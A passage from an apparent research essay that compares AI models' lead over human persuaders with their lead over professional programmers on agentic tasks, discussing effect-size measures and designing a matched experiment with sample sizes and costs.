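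An average attitude change of six points could also mean either that everyone moved by six points or that one person in ten moved by 60. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by counting the people who change sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of initial opponents won over was 16.5 percentage points higher with AI than with human persuaders, with an interval from 12.9 to 20.1. The share of people won over is at least the same kind of number as the share of tasks passed. But the result depends on where researchers set the threshold. If it is 50, someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as a success, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 counts as a failure.

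### Three measures relative to people

Three other measures drop the original units and keep only the comparison with people. The simplest is the AI's rank among individual humans:

R = (L + T / 2) / n

n is the number of people, L is the number whose average result is lower than the AI's, and T is the number who tie with it. An R of 0.9 means the AI does better than 90% of the people.

A second measure expresses the AI's lead in units of the spread between humans:

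d = (M_A − M_H) / s_H

M_A and M_H are the average results of the AI and the humans, and s_H is the standard deviation of the humans' true skill. A person's true skill is the average they would reach over very many attempts. If true skill follows a bell curve, a d of 2 puts the AI ahead of about 98% of people.

The last measure is the chance that one AI attempt beats one human attempt, with ties counting half:

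W = P(A > H) + ½ P(A = H)

A and H are the results of one randomly chosen attempt by each side, and a W of 50% means they are level. If the results of both sides follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s, then

W = Φ((M_A − M_H) / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because both attempts vary. On a pass-or-fail task, the AI wins outright when it passes and the human fails, and every pair in which both pass or both fail is a tie. The formula then becomes very simple:

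W = ½ + (p_A − p_H) / 2

An AI that passes 80% of the time and a human who passes 60% of the time give a W of 60%.

### A lead that is both huge and slight

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the AI led elite debaters by 6.0 points. The researchers estimated the spread of true skill between persuaders at 0.7 points, so d, the lead divided by that spread, is about 8.6. If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, we would expect none of the eight billion people alive to be that far above the average debater.

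The d of 0.7 is fragile because the spread among the debaters is uncertain. When the researchers estimated it from the debaters alone, they got zero, which would make d infinite, so they used a figure pooled from all their groups instead. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in that experiment, so chance could easily hide real differences in skill. If the true spread were 2 points, d would be 3.

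Results vary much more between single conversations than between persuaders. Suppose the results of individual conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's starting views. W is then Φ(6.0 / 28.3), or 58%, so the AI would lose about four of every ten paired conversations to a debater.

The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption, but the published results suggest it is about right. The comparison between the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI used 1,081 and 1,396 conversations, and its confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 1.6. If the conversations were independent, that width implies a standard deviation of about 21 points.

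Both descriptions of the 6.0-point lead are correct. In one conversation, the persuadee's knowledge and stubbornness affect the result more than who is arguing. Over many conversations, the differences between persuadees average out, and the AI's lead becomes obvious.

| Conversations held by each side | Chance that the AI's average is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 98% |

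The first row is relevant to a charity that wants one landowner to sell a field, and the last row to a campaign that writes to 100,000 voters.

Rank has a similar problem. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates of individual skill put the AI ahead of every debater, so R is 100%. But each debater had 18 conversations, so their raw average would typically differ from their true average by nearly 5 points. If every debater were truly 6 points worse than the AI, about six of the 56 would still score above it by luck, and R based on raw averages would be about 90%. Researchers who report a rank therefore have to say whether it uses raw results or estimates of skill.

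### Opus 4.6 against canvassers

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a convenient example because researchers have tested it on both persuasion and agency. It is no longer among the strongest models. Hackenburg and colleagues chose it for their donation experiment because it had been the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments.

In those ten-minute chats, Opus 4.6 raised donations from the £1 bonus by 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did. The width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 43 pence between people, which makes W about 60%. But donations don't follow a bell curve, since people could only give between nothing and £1. If everyone had given either nothing or the whole pound, the pass-or-fail formula would apply and W would be 57%.

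The attitude experiments give nearly the same result. AI models as a group led the canvassers by 5.9 points in chats of about 14 minutes. With a standard deviation of 20, that lead corresponds to a W of 58%. Opus 4.6's figure was probably a little higher, because the group included weaker models.

### Opus 4.6 against programmers

METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6's software time horizon is a corrected figure. METR first published a horizon for the model on February 20, 2026. On March 3 it fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. METR reports that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the first figure for Opus 4.6 could have been as high as 15 hours.

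With a 12-hour horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 is predicted to succeed on about 91% of 14-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which is 3.4 doublings below 12 hours. The log-odds of an 80% success rate are 1.39, so the slope is 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.41 per doubling of task length. METR's formula uses natural logarithms, which turns the same slope into 0.6. Mistaking 0.6 for the slope per doubling would raise the prediction to about 97%.

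That prediction depends much less on the choice of tasks than the horizon does. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a few long public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them. With the public tasks removed, the curve still predicts success on about 90% of 14-minute tasks.

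The curve's shape is a bigger worry. METR found that it tends to overestimate how often AI models succeed at easy tasks, which they occasionally fail. To see how much this mattered, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten out to fit failures on short tasks. Opus 4.6 therefore fails some tasks about as long as a persuasion chat, perhaps more than 9% of the time.

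*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives the matching curve for METR's professionals. They succeed half the time on 98-minute tasks, and their log-odds of success fall by 0.38 each time task length doubles. A 14-minute task is 2.8 doublings shorter, so their log-odds are 1.07 and their predicted success rate is 74%. Opus 4.6 leads by 17 points, which makes W 58%. For ten-minute tasks, the length of the donation chats, the rates are 93% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for the professionals, and W is again close to 58%. Both lengths fall within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found difficulty to be flat.

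The AI's advantage over professionals is therefore about the same in both domains when measured by W, but it could look far larger in persuasion when measured by d. If professional programmers' true pass rates on these tasks had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is only a guess, a 17-point lead would be a d of 1.7, compared with 8.6 against the debaters. Most of that difference would come from how much people differ in each field, because even a small lead produces a large d when everyone is about equally skilled.

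### How good were the programmers?

The 74% is probably too low for motivated professionals. METR's pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess or quit, and Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing the human curve directly with an AI's. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* tries two stronger sets of hypothetical professionals, who pass 50% or 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% that METR's data imply. Applying them to Opus 4.6 gives these leads:

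| Professionals' success on 16-hour tasks | AI advantage at 14 minutes | AI advantage at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, from METR's data | 17 points | 26 points |
| 50%, assumed | 9 points | 0 points |
| 80%, assumed | 2 points | −26 points |

The assumption about human effort decides whether the AI is far ahead or far behind on eight-hour tasks, but it matters much less on 14-minute tasks. However, these versions mainly raise human success on long tasks, and some contractors may have given up on short ones too. Professionals would match Opus 4.6 on 14-minute tasks only if about two-thirds of their failures came from the pay scheme, boredom or interruptions, which is possible but would be a large share.

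A reasonable conclusion is that Opus 4.6 is not clearly worse than paid professionals at agentic tasks as short as a persuasion chat. It might be better than them or about equal. The evidence for even this conclusion has several weaknesses.

METR and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited their professionals in different ways. The canvassers came from a single fundraising firm and argued for policies that the debaters had picked. METR recruited people with strong credentials, and some apparently had a say in which tasks they attempted. METR's group should therefore have been the stronger of the two relative to its field, which makes the AI's lead over them more impressive. However, the human curve comes from METR's original 170 tasks and Opus 4.6's from a later set of about 230, so the two curves don't describe exactly the same work.

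The software tasks were also unusually tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and found that AI models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Very few of METR's tasks punished a single mistake, and none involved another person or AI, whereas a persuasion chat always involves another person. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is scored on its overall quality, and not only on whether it passes automatic tests.

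The comparison therefore sets fairly messy persuasion against tidy programming. This doesn't obviously favor the AI, because messy tasks are harder for people too. But if messiness lowers AI agents' performance more than programmers', the AI's lead on real 14-minute jobs would be smaller than 17 points or could disappear.

### What a pass rate near 100% hides

Pass/fail scoring also limits how high W can go. If professionals pass 74% of tasks, an AI that passes every task has a W of only 63%, because it can only tie when the human passes. Opus 4.6's 58% is therefore about two-thirds of the way from a draw to the highest possible score. W can go much higher in a persuasion chat, since one persuader can nearly always move someone further than the other did. A W of 58% may therefore represent a much larger advantage in the agent tasks than in a persuasion chat.

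Out of 100 pairs of attempts at a 14-minute task, the AI and the professional would both pass in about 68. These pairs count as ties, even if one did the work better or faster. If researchers instead gave the win in these pairs to whoever finished first, and the AI was faster in nine out of ten, W would rise from 58% to 86%. That rule would be defensible in a comparison at natural speed, where a persuasive AI already benefits from being fast.

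Even simple ratios can lead to opposite conclusions near the ceiling. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI persuaded 48% of initial opponents and human persuaders persuaded about 32%.

| | Persuasion | 14-minute agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI success rate | 48% | 91% |
| Human success rate | 32% | 74% |
| AI successes for each human success | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Human failures for each AI failure | 1.3 | 2.9 |

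The AI's advantage is larger in persuasion if researchers use the ratio of successes, and larger in agent tasks if they use the ratio of failures. Both ratios are valid. A charity might care most about how many people it persuades, while a hospital might care most about how often a software repair fails.

Faulty tasks also make high scores hard to compare. If the automatic scoring is broken on 3% of tasks, a perfect AI scores 97%, and a difference of two or three points between an AI and a professional means very little. This is one reason METR doesn't publish time horizons for a 99% success rate. Another is that it would need many more short tasks to measure such a high rate accurately.

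Differences are more likely to show on harder tasks. According to Cotra, METR had 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably. Researchers can learn much more about the limits of its agency from those results than from another hundred easy repairs. But there is no eight-hour persuasion experiment to compare them with, so researchers comparing the two domains at 14 minutes need short tasks that professionals often fail.

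### Scores without equal units

Even with better tasks, scores for ability would still lack equal units, which is a more basic objection. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that one point on an AI test, or one hour of time horizon, is always the same amount of ability.

Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If every hour of horizon represented the same amount of ability, that release would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined. The same step is about 1.3 doublings, which looks far more ordinary, but the data can't show that doublings are the right unit either. In January 2026, METR published a warning from one of the method's main authors that people overstate how precise the horizons are, but even perfectly precise horizons would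 lack equal units.

The measures based on people have the same problem. With a standard deviation of 20 points between conversations, a persuader needs a lead of about 6 points to raise W from 50% to 58%. Raising W from 90% to 98% requires increasing the lead by about 22 points. An eight-percentage-point difference in W can therefore represent very different amounts of persuasion. The unit of d also varies in meaning, because one standard deviation among canvassers need not be the same amount of skill as one standard deviation among programmers.

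Subtracting the AI's advantage in agent tasks from its advantage in persuasion assumes that both are measured in equal units, so the size of the gap always depends partly on the choice of scale. That choice can also change which domain has the larger advantage, as the ratios of successes and failures show.

A ranking may survive the objection because it needs only an order. Stretching one part of the agreement scale and squeezing another changes the size of every lead, so d can change completely. But it doesn't change which of two conversations moved someone to a higher rating, so W stays the same, because it depends only on which result is higher. R is nearly as stable, although stretching the scale could swap the order of two people whose averages are close.

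Suppose an AI outranks 95% of working canvassers and 70% of working programmers on tasks of the same length. The AI stands higher among canvassers than among programmers, whatever the true units of skill are. The 25-point gap is a difference in rank, not in amount of ability, so tracking whether it shrinks from 25 to 20 as models improve would be a mistake. The ranking also holds only for the tasks in the test. An AI that outranks canvassers in text chats with strangers might not outrank them on the doorstep.

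Ranks also have a ceiling, because an AI that beats everyone in both fields gets 100% in each. Below that level, researchers could rank an AI in agent tasks by giving every programmer the same tasks, and enough of those tasks to separate skill from luck. With 20 tasks each, the pass rate of a typical programmer in METR's group would have a standard error of about 10 points, so a 17-point lead over any one person could easily be chance. METR hasn't published a ranking of individual baseliners. The evidence puts Opus 4.6 ahead of typical canvassers in short chats, and ahead of or level with typical programmers on short repairs, but it can't show which field the model ranks higher in.

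## A complete matched experiment, with sample sizes and costs

To find out whether AI's lead over people is larger in persuasion than in agent tasks, researchers need to run both tests in one experiment, with the same AI models and the same conditions. The design here uses two models from different companies and keeps each at one version and one reasoning setting until the last session ends. It varies three conditions:

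- task length: one 14-minute session, or six weekly ones, which take about 90 minutes including time to read notes
- comparators: novices or professionals
- stakes: nothing to lose, or £20 of the persuadee's or client's own money

People and AI get the same instructions, answer format and tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends. The paper also proposes drawing human baselines from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would be a good pool of novices once anyone with training in the field is screened out.

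The long agent task must also be split into six sittings, with a new fault each week that depends on the previous repair. The breaks will slow the programmers down. Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information even without such breaks, so both groups should keep notes.

Each attempt passes or fails. At low stakes, a persuader passes by moving someone from below 50 to above 50 on the agreement scale. At modest stakes, a persuader passes if the person gives away at least half of the £20. Researchers then run a pretest to find repairs that programmers finish about as often as canvassers succeed. A 50% success rate would be ideal, but if canvassers persuade only 30% of people, the repairs should be ones that 30% of programmers finish.

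### Which groups to keep

The three conditions make eight combinations in each domain, so the experiment needs 16 groups of human performers across the two domains. The AI needs only eight groups, because researchers can compare the same AI results with both novices and professionals. Persuasion also needs control conversations.

| Length | Comparator | Stakes | Existing persuasion evidence | Existing agent evidence | Keep? |
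|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 min | Novice | Low | Partly filled: random laypeople in Hackenburg and colleagues | Empty | |
| 14 min | Novice | Modest | Empty | Empty | Yes |
| 14 min | Professional | Low | Partly filled: canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues | Partly filled: short tasks in Kwa and colleagues | Yes |
| 14 min | Professional | Modest | Partly filled: canvassers, with only £1 at stake | Empty | |
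| 6 × 14 min | Novice | Low | Barely filled: 22 people who talked to human operators for a week | Empty | Yes |
| 6 × 14 min | Novice | Modest | Empty | Empty | |
| 6 × 14 min | Professional | Low | Empty | Partly filled: longer tasks in Kwa and colleagues, in one sitting | |
| 6 × 14 min | Professional | Modest | Partly filled: debt collectors against an older, scripted AI | Partly filled: Remote Labor Index, without a human pass rate | Yes |

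Researchers can answer the main question with a single row if they fill it in for both domains. The last row is the best choice because it is furthest from the usual persuasion test and closest to paid work.

 

The other three rows marked "Yes" help show which conditions matter. Two of the four kept rows are long and two are short. Each pair has one novice row and one professional row, and one row at each level of stakes. The average gap in the long rows minus the average gap in the short rows therefore gives the effect of length on the gap. The same method works for expertise and stakes.

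This halves the number of human groups, but it assumes that the conditions don't interact. If higher stakes affected professionals differently from novices, the difference would look like an effect of length. Interactions are likely, since novices may fail nearly every repair whatever the stakes. The estimated effects of the separate conditions are therefore provisional, but the main row's result doesn't depend on this assumption.

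### The main estimate and four possible results

The main estimate is the gap between the domains in the last row:

G = (P_AI − P_pro) − (A_AI − A_pro)

P is the percentage of persuadees that the AI or the professionals won over, and A is the percentage of repairs that they finished. W is the chance that an AI attempt beats a human one, and the gap in W is half of G.

If the pretest matched the tasks perfectly, the professionals' two success rates would cancel, and G would be the AI's success rate in persuasion minus its success rate in agent tasks. The main experiment still needs professionals because the pretest match will be partly due to chance.

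Researchers also have to decide in advance which gaps are too small to matter. Ten points in either direction is a reasonable limit. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a nonsignificant result is not enough to show that a gap has vanished, because the study may have been too small to detect it. By August 2016, 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", almost always based on a nonsignificant result.

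An equivalence test avoids this mistake by running two tests. One tries to reject a gap of 10 points or more, and the other tries to reject a gap of −10 or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and 10, and researchers can treat the gap as negligible. The preregistered rules would be these, with examples that assume a standard error of 3.4 points:

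| Result | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The gap vanishes | The 90% interval lies between −10 and 10 | G = 2, 90% interval −4 to 8 |
| The gap survives | It has not vanished, and the 95% interval is above zero | G = 12, 95% interval 5 to 19 |
| The gap reverses | It has not vanished, and the 95% interval is below zero | G = −12, 95% interval −19 to −5 |
| Cannot be determined | None of the above | G = 6, 95% interval −1 to 13 |

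A very large study could find a gap of 3 points with an interval from 1 to 5. That gap is real, but under these rules it counts as vanished because it is too small to matter.

A gap can remain after matching only if it exists under unequal conditions. We can check for one in the kept rows by subtracting the AI's lead over programmers in long repairs from its lead over novices in short chats, both at modest stakes. If the difference isn't positive, the usual mismatch in length and expertise did not produce a gap.

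*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of how AI helps people should describe how AI changes what people do, rather than be built around a single yes-or-no test. A yes-or-no result is more useful here because the claim being tested is itself a comparison, but researchers should also publish the estimate for every row.

### How many people the experiment needs

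The simplest calculation is for one AI advantage on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the 5% level, each group needs

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between conversations, about 20 points. Detecting a 4-point advantage, close to the AI's lead over coached debaters, takes about 390 persuadees per group. Detecting 1.5 points, the lead that Hackenburg and colleagues found months later, takes about 2,790.

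Six 14-minute sessions at the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour cost £196 per persuadee. The professional group would cost about £77,000 with enough persuadees to detect the 4-point advantage, and about £547,000 with enough to detect the 1.5-point one.

Measuring the gap, G, takes more people than measuring either advantage alone. A pass-or-fail result with a 50% success rate has a standard deviation of 50 points, so detecting a 10-point advantage in one domain takes about 390 attempts per group. G combines the random errors of four groups instead of two, which doubles the requirement to about 780 per group. The equivalence test needs slightly more, about 860 per group, which is double the 429 that Lakens gives for comparing two groups with a limit of 0.2 standard deviations.

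Researchers who skip this step can miss a real difference between conditions. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, if a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, groups of the same size give only a 51% chance of detecting that a second condition eliminates it. If the second condition removes only 70% of the effect, each group has to be four times as large to keep the 80% chance.

The blog also warns against inferring that two effects differ because only one is significant. Suppose the AI's lead is 8 points in persuasion, with an interval from 1 to 15, and 6 points in agent tasks, with an interval from −1 to 13. Only the lead in persuasion is significant, but the two leads differ by just 2 points.

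A stricter significance level would increase the required sample size again. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the level at 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. Detecting a 10-point gap would then take about 1,330 attempts per group.

### Shared persuaders and drop-outs

Persuadees who talk to the same canvasser are not fully independent, because they all get that canvasser's strengths and weaknesses. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

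1 + (m − 1) ρ

where m is the number of persuadees per canvasser and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between canvassers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' single chats, persuaders' true skill varied by about 0.7 points and conversations by about 20, so ρ was only about 0.001.

Differences between persuaders may build up over a campaign, so therapy trials are a useful guide to ρ. *Self-Harm Intervention*, the plan for a trial of family therapy, gives an expected ρ of around 0.01 and no higher than 0.05. With 15 persuadees per canvasser, a ρ of 0.01 multiplies the sample by 1.14, raising it from 860 to 980 and requiring 65 canvassers. A ρ of 0.05 would raise it to about 1,460. Only the human group needs this correction, because every persuadee in an AI group talks to one of the two models under test.

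Extra persuadees are a poor substitute for more canvassers. If canvassers' true skill varies by 2 points, detecting a 1.5-point advantage would take about 10,500 persuadees per group with 19 canvassers, but about 3,600 with 60.

Researchers also need to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. They can calculate the number to recruit by dividing the required sample size by the share of people they expect to stay. *Randomised controlled trial of a psychotherapeutic intervention to improve quality of life* allowed for losing 25% of its participants. At that rate, researchers who need 980 persuadees should recruit about 1,310. Recruiting more people restores the sample size but doesn't make the remaining groups comparable, so the analysis still needs Lee bounds.

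The correction for repeated attempts by the same person is larger for programmers. If their true pass rates vary by 10 points, ρ is 0.04, and the experiment needs about 1,170 attempts from 117 people making ten repairs each. The sample doesn't need an allowance for drop-outs, because a programmer who quits is counted as failing the repair.

### What it would cost

With 860 as the starting number for every group, 5% drop-out in the short chats, and hourly rates of £140 for professionals and £12 for novices, the human performers in the four kept rows would cost about £570,000:

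| Kept row | Persuaders | People doing agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Long, professional, modest stakes | £224,000 | £229,000 |
| Long, novice, low stakes | £19,000 | £20,000 |
| Short, professional, low stakes | £34,000 | £38,000 |
| Short, novice, modest stakes | £3,000 | £3,000 |

These figures assume that people who drop out of a campaign do so halfway through on average. The long professional groups account for about four-fifths of the total, and running all eight rows would double it to about £1.14 million.

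Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that minimum, the long professional group would cost about $82,000. The higher figure in the table comes from paying programmers and canvassers the same.

METR's spending suggests the estimate is realistic. At $50 an hour, Kwa and colleagues' 2,529 hours of human attempts would have cost about $126,000. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein put the cost of the main human baselines between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The long programmer group here would work about 1,640 hours, nearly two-thirds of Kwa and colleagues' total.

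Rein also said that creating the tasks costs more than paying people to attempt them. This experiment needs new six-part repairs, so the agent side will cost more than wages alone. Rein estimated that on longer tasks, running the AI cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person, which would put 860 long AI runs under £20,000.

The four rows would need about 10,000 persuadees, including small control groups. Paying them £12 an hour adds about £94,000, and the £20 stakes for persuadees and clients add about £180,000. The total is around £850,000, excluding bonuses, staff and task creation.

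Recruiting enough people to persuade may be harder than funding the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as they could from Prolific within their schedule and budget, and got 6,923. An experiment that needs 10,000, most of them opponents of the policy or cause, would probably need several recruitment sites.

### Does matching distort what it measures?

Programmers don't normally work in 14-minute sittings a week apart, and canvassers don't normally type. Making the two jobs alike could remove what makes each difficult, such as getting a stranger's attention or understanding a huge program.

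For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who run trials of how AI affects people's performance. One pointed out that researchers must restrict what participants can do to study anything, and that finding no effect on one route to a goal doesn't rule out an effect on the others. Likewise, a matched experiment can show whether unequal test conditions explain the gap, but not how well either side does under normal working conditions.

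Matching on success rates can also distort the comparison. To find people whom canvassers win over half the time, researchers will probably have to choose mild opponents, while repairs that half of programmers fail are fairly hard. The experiment would then compare easy persuasion tasks with hard programming tasks. Repeating the main row at a 30% success rate would show whether the gap depends on using a 50% rate, but would add about £450,000 in professionals' pay.

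### Would other tasks give another answer?

Results from a small task set can depend heavily on which tasks it includes. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

A matched experiment is less sensitive than that, because it compares success rates and doesn't extrapolate a curve. But suppose the AI's lead over programmers varies between repairs with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 40 repairs, the standard error of the average lead can't fall below 4.7 points, however many people attempt each one. With 200 repairs, the minimum is 2.1 points. So it is better to have about six people attempt each of 200 repairs than to have 29 people attempt each of 40.

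The persuasion tasks need to cover a range of topics for the same reason, since the AI's lead over human persuaders also varied between policy proposals. Even a broad sample supports conclusions only about similar tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating any single study as evidence about one setup.

### What if the models change?

A campaign experiment could take a year to plan and run, and a company can change a model during that time without announcing it. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had noticed a model refusing more requests after an update that removed access to the earlier version.

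The best protection against the model changing during the experiment is a written promise from the company to keep one version available. Researchers could also use a model with downloadable weights and run it themselves. Either way, they should give each model the same small set of test questions every day to catch unannounced changes. They should also run the human and AI groups in the same weeks so that news events affect both equally.

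The models will still become outdated. Paskov and colleagues' experts note that trials with human participants are hard to repeat on newer models because each repeat needs new people. The problem is smaller here because the professionals are the expensive participants, and a new model doesn't change how well they perform. Adding a new model to the main row would take about 1,150 more persuadees, at a total of roughly £17,000 in pay, plus the AI runs and the £20 stakes. The repeat should also include a small new group of canvassers, in case persuadees have become harder or easier to persuade since the original experiment.

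### A cheaper first version

A first experiment could cover only the short, professional, low-stakes row, where both domains already have suitable methods and some data. It would also treat gaps of up to 15 points as negligible, instead of 10, which cuts the starting sample size from 860 to about 380 per group.

With the same corrections, that means about 460 chats by 30 canvassers and 520 repairs by 52 programmers. The professionals would cost about £32,000, and 1,000 persuadees another £3,000. METR's existing tasks could supply many of the repairs, but finding the ones that professionals often fail would require a pretest, at about £3,300 for a hundred attempts.

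Each programmer would work for less than two and a half hours, which should make it easier to recruit people who dislike working without AI. METR (2026) suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to address this problem in its own research.

This version would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 points, so it could easily miss a smaller one. It also couldn't show what happens over six sessions or with £20 at stake. For another £12,000, canvassers could run full campaigns with 60 persuadees. Sixty is too few for a useful comparison with AI, but these campaigns would show roughly how many people drop out and how often canvassers succeed, which researchers need to know before committing £850,000.
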